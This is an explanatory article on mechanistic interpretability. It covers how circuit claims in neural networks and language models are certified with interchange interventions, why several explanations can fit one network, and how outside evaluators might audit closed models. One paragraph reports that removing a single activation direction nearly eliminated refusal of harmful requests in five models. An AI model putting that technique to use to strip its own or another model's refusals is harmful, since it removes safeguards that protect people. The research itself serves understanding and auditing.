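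The researchers tried every set of hidden units on all 512 combinations of base, donor and final digits. They defined the circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set with a success rate above a threshold, such as 90%.

The same method works on language models. The base prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In the donor prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the next word should be "John". The researchers take the outputs of some attention heads at the last token of the donor prompt and copy them into the model's run on the base prompt. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers "John" to "Mary".

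### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues trained 30 of the small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. Despite their identical accuracy, the networks differed in circuit size at the 90% threshold. Ten had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three and one had a size of four.

Some differences in circuit size are mostly due to the choice of threshold. During the training of one language model, the success rate of the best pair of heads fell from 95.8% to 93.7% and later rose to 96.3%. At a threshold of 95%, the circuit size therefore rose from two heads to three and then fell again, though the model's accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

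Other differences are too large to explain this way. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the best pair of heads succeeded only 46.6% of the time, and it took three heads to pass 90%. Another group trained five models with the same design from different random starting points, and in each of these a single pair succeeded between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate.

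### How much evidence a claim needs

He and colleagues also worked out how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. They call a claim certified if it passes a test whose probability of accepting a false claim is at most $\alpha$, whatever the true mechanism is and however often the experimenter checks the results.

The cost depends on the false alternatives. Each trial gives some evidence against an alternative, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The information distance, $D^*$, is the average evidence per trial against the alternative that is hardest to exclude, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available experiments in the best way. Any test that is sure to certify a true claim in the end needs, on average, at least

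$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. If $\alpha$ is 5%, the top of the fraction is about 3.0.

For the claim that copying a certain pair of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, the alternative hardest to exclude is a success rate of exactly 90%. If the true rate is 98%, $D^*$ is about 0.051 and the minimum is 58 interventions. If it is 91%, $D^*$ falls to 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. The claim is true in both cases, but near the threshold the minimum grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and 90%.

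If $D^*$ is zero, some mechanism that makes the claim false can produce the same data, or data arbitrarily close to it. No valid test can then accept the claim more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, however many trials it uses.

### A recurrent network and its feed-forward twin

He and colleagues built a pair of networks where this happens. One is a recurrent network of four units, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, each unit should become 1 if an odd number of the other three are 1, and 0 otherwise, but it takes the wrong value 15% to 22% of the time. The input is the starting value of unit 1, and the output is its value two steps later.

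After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 have each combined unit 1's starting value with those of two other units. When unit 1 combines these three results, every other starting value appears twice and cancels out, leaving only unit 1's. With the errors included, the output equals the input 57.8% of the time.

The other network is a feed-forward chain, in which information only moves forward. It copies the input from unit 1 to unit 2 and then to unit 3, and each copy is right 69.7% of the time. The output equals the input if both copies are right or both are wrong:

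$$0.697^2 + 0.303^2 \approx 0.578.$$

The probabilities match for every starting state, so each trial has a likelihood ratio of 1. The claim that He and colleagues tested was about integrated information. This quantity, which comes from a theory of consciousness, measures how much of a system's causal structure is lost when the system is cut into parts in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. If the experimenter sees only the inputs and outputs, $D^*$ is zero for the claim that integrated information is above zero, whether or not the quantity has anything to do with consciousness.

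Recording unit 2 after the first step distinguishes the twins. When units 3 and 4 start with different values, unit 2 in the recurrent network takes the opposite value to unit 1 in 80% of trials, whereas in the chain it usually copies unit 1. Averaged over all starting states, and with a sensor that misreads 10% of trials, identifying the network at odds of 20 to 1 takes about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

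The twins match only at this delay. If the experimenter read the output after one step or three, and moved the chain's output unit to match, the probabilities would differ and the experimenter could tell the twins apart without any internal recording. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin for any chosen delay, but their construction adds a copy of every unit for each step. For a delay of 100 steps, the four-unit network's twin would have 404 units.

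Certifying a claim can also take many trials even when the claim is true by a wide margin, because a slight change to a network can make its integrated information jump. In one family of networks, integrated information is always either below 0.273 bits or above 0.870 bits. Just above the jump, the claim that it exceeds 0.5 bits is true by a wide margin, but a slight change to the network would make it false. As the network's distance from the jump shrinks from 0.04 to 0.000625, the minimum number of trials needed to certify the claim rises from about 3,200 to about 13 million.

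### Audits of seven language models

He and colleagues then audited seven open-weight language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour. For each of 16 pairings of a model with a task, they searched for candidate sets of attention heads and estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot. They then wrote down 14 claims, such as "at most three heads are enough to succeed more than 90% of the time", predicted the resources needed to test each one, and tested them on newly drawn prompts.

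They dropped one claim because testing it would have taken too many interventions, and certified 220 of the other 223, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89% of these claims. The three claims they could not certify all involved the smallest model and a threshold of 98%. The best sets in those cases succeeded between 98.0% and 98.1% of the time, which was too close to the threshold to settle in 200,000 interventions.

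The researchers registered only claims that the pilot had already supported, so the figure of 220 out of 223 doesn't estimate how often claims about circuits are true. The 220 claims aren't separate discoveries either, since those about the same model and task differ only in the threshold or the number of heads allowed. The audits are better evidence that researchers can predict how much testing such a claim will need and then test it without fooling themselves. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, a simpler method that tries many sets of heads on the same 100 prompts and trusts the best result accepted it 38% of the time.

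The claims were also very narrow. The prompts came from a few templates and had one-token answers, and the interventions changed only the last position. An intervention counted as successful if the model gave the donor's answer a higher probability than the base answer, even if a third word was more probable than both. In one pairing, the model counted as 98.3% accurate although the right answer was its most probable next token on only 7% of prompts.

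Certifying a set of attention heads establishes that the answer can be switched by changing those heads, but not how the network computed the information they carry. The smallest certified set in GPT-2 small includes none of the "name mover" heads, which belong to the published circuit for the same task, so much of the mechanism lies outside the set.

Showing that no smaller set would work is harder, because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a single model took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. He and colleagues established the exact circuit size in six of the 16 pairings. For naming capitals, the circuit had two heads in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion, so circuit size doesn't simply increase with model size.

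The researchers applied the same method to the refusal of harmful requests. Five models initially refused between 65% and 91% of these requests, and removing one direction from each model's activations cut this to at most 1.4%. The researchers checked only whether a refusal phrase appeared in the first 12 tokens, so garbled text would also have counted as not refusing. But adding such a direction made the same models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests, which is harder to attribute to general damage. Together these results are good evidence that the direction influences refusal, though other things may influence it too.

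### Several explanations of one network

Even complete access to a network may not lead to a single explanation of it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, and 85 of these computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, the neurons in each of these circuits could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways.

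Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from an algorithm to the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two have different intermediate results. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved exactly like the algorithms' intermediate results under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

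XOR has only four possible inputs, which may be why many explanations fit. Fewer explanations fit networks that learned several functions at once, but more fit larger networks. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

Some evidence points to the same problem in language models. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that requires identifying the hero of *The Lion King*, Simba, and then his enemy, Scar. Copying 12 neurons' activations from a question about the hero often made a model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases where this kind of switch worked, either of two non-overlapping groups of neurons could produce it alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different circuits that do the same job in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

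The circuit found also depends on the analyst's choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the circuit behind the task about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under European AI law. Two random statements disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to a widely spread circuit in the early layers, and the next most common to a small circuit in the late layers. When Mahale held the circuit's size fixed and left it out of the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a similar instability when researchers swap in equivalent examples.

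### What a certified claim leaves open

Mahale and He et al. studied the same model on the same task, and their results are compatible. He et al. specified the intervention, the prompts and the threshold, and found three heads that switch the answer 90.5% of the time. Their claim that some set of three heads is enough needs only one example, so finding another set wouldn't refute it. But someone who claims to have found *the* circuit, or *the* algorithm, has to show that the alternatives are wrong.

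More evidence could settle the question of the twins, because a recording can show how the two networks differ. Méloux and colleagues, however, already had all of the XOR network's weights, and both algorithms passed the standard test of whether a network implements an algorithm. More trials of the same kind would not distinguish between the algorithms. Researchers would need a stricter test, such as one that requires an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

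Researchers might also decide that they don't need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics with different basic quantities and the same predictions. For predicting or controlling a model, several explanations may do equally well. But to establish whether a model reasons in one way rather than another, researchers have to choose between them. This is sometimes possible. For example, the Clock and Pizza methods of modular addition can be told apart because they predict different gradients.

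### From a circuit to a benchmark score

A circuit for one simple task also covers only a small part of the process behind a benchmark score. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed two attention heads to name capitals and three to answer the multiple-choice questions. Yavuz's groups of neurons still worked on rewordings of the same question, but had much weaker effects on other questions of the same form. A benchmark of 500 varied questions might therefore require many separate analyses.

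Interventions are also harder to interpret when a model writes a reasoning trace. If the trace already contains "85", an intervention at the last token may identify only the attention heads that copy it into the answer. The computation that produced 85 could be spread over thousands of earlier tokens. None of the audited claims concerned how many approaches a model considered, so they aren't evidence of how broadly it searched.

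### Working with little or no access

Recording only part of a system can leave a question about it open. He and colleagues left one unit of a four-unit network unrecorded and observed the other three for one step. The data fitted networks with integrated information anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits, out of a maximum of 1.21, and more trials of the same kind could not narrow the range. In five-unit networks with two unrecorded units, recordings of any length revealed only the product of those two units' reliabilities (on a scale from 0 to 1), so values of 0.8 and 0.4 would look the same as 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one of the unrecorded units once was enough to tell such networks apart.

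Companies usually keep the weights of their commercial models private, so an outside evaluator can neither record activations nor intervene on them. Studying a similar open model is a poor substitute, because even the five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting points each relied on a different pair of attention heads.

An evaluator without access to a system's internals can still choose questions on which the rival processes would probably give different answers. For the twins, this would mean reading the output at another delay. If no such questions exist, the evaluator should leave open which process produced the output.

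The evaluator can also ask the company to run interventions. The test by He and colleagues needs only a record of which interventions succeeded, so a company could take part without releasing its weights. The claim and the threshold should be fixed in advance, and the evaluator should choose the prompts after the company has named the heads. The evaluator would still have to trust the company to report the results honestly and to run the interventions on the same model that was benchmarked.
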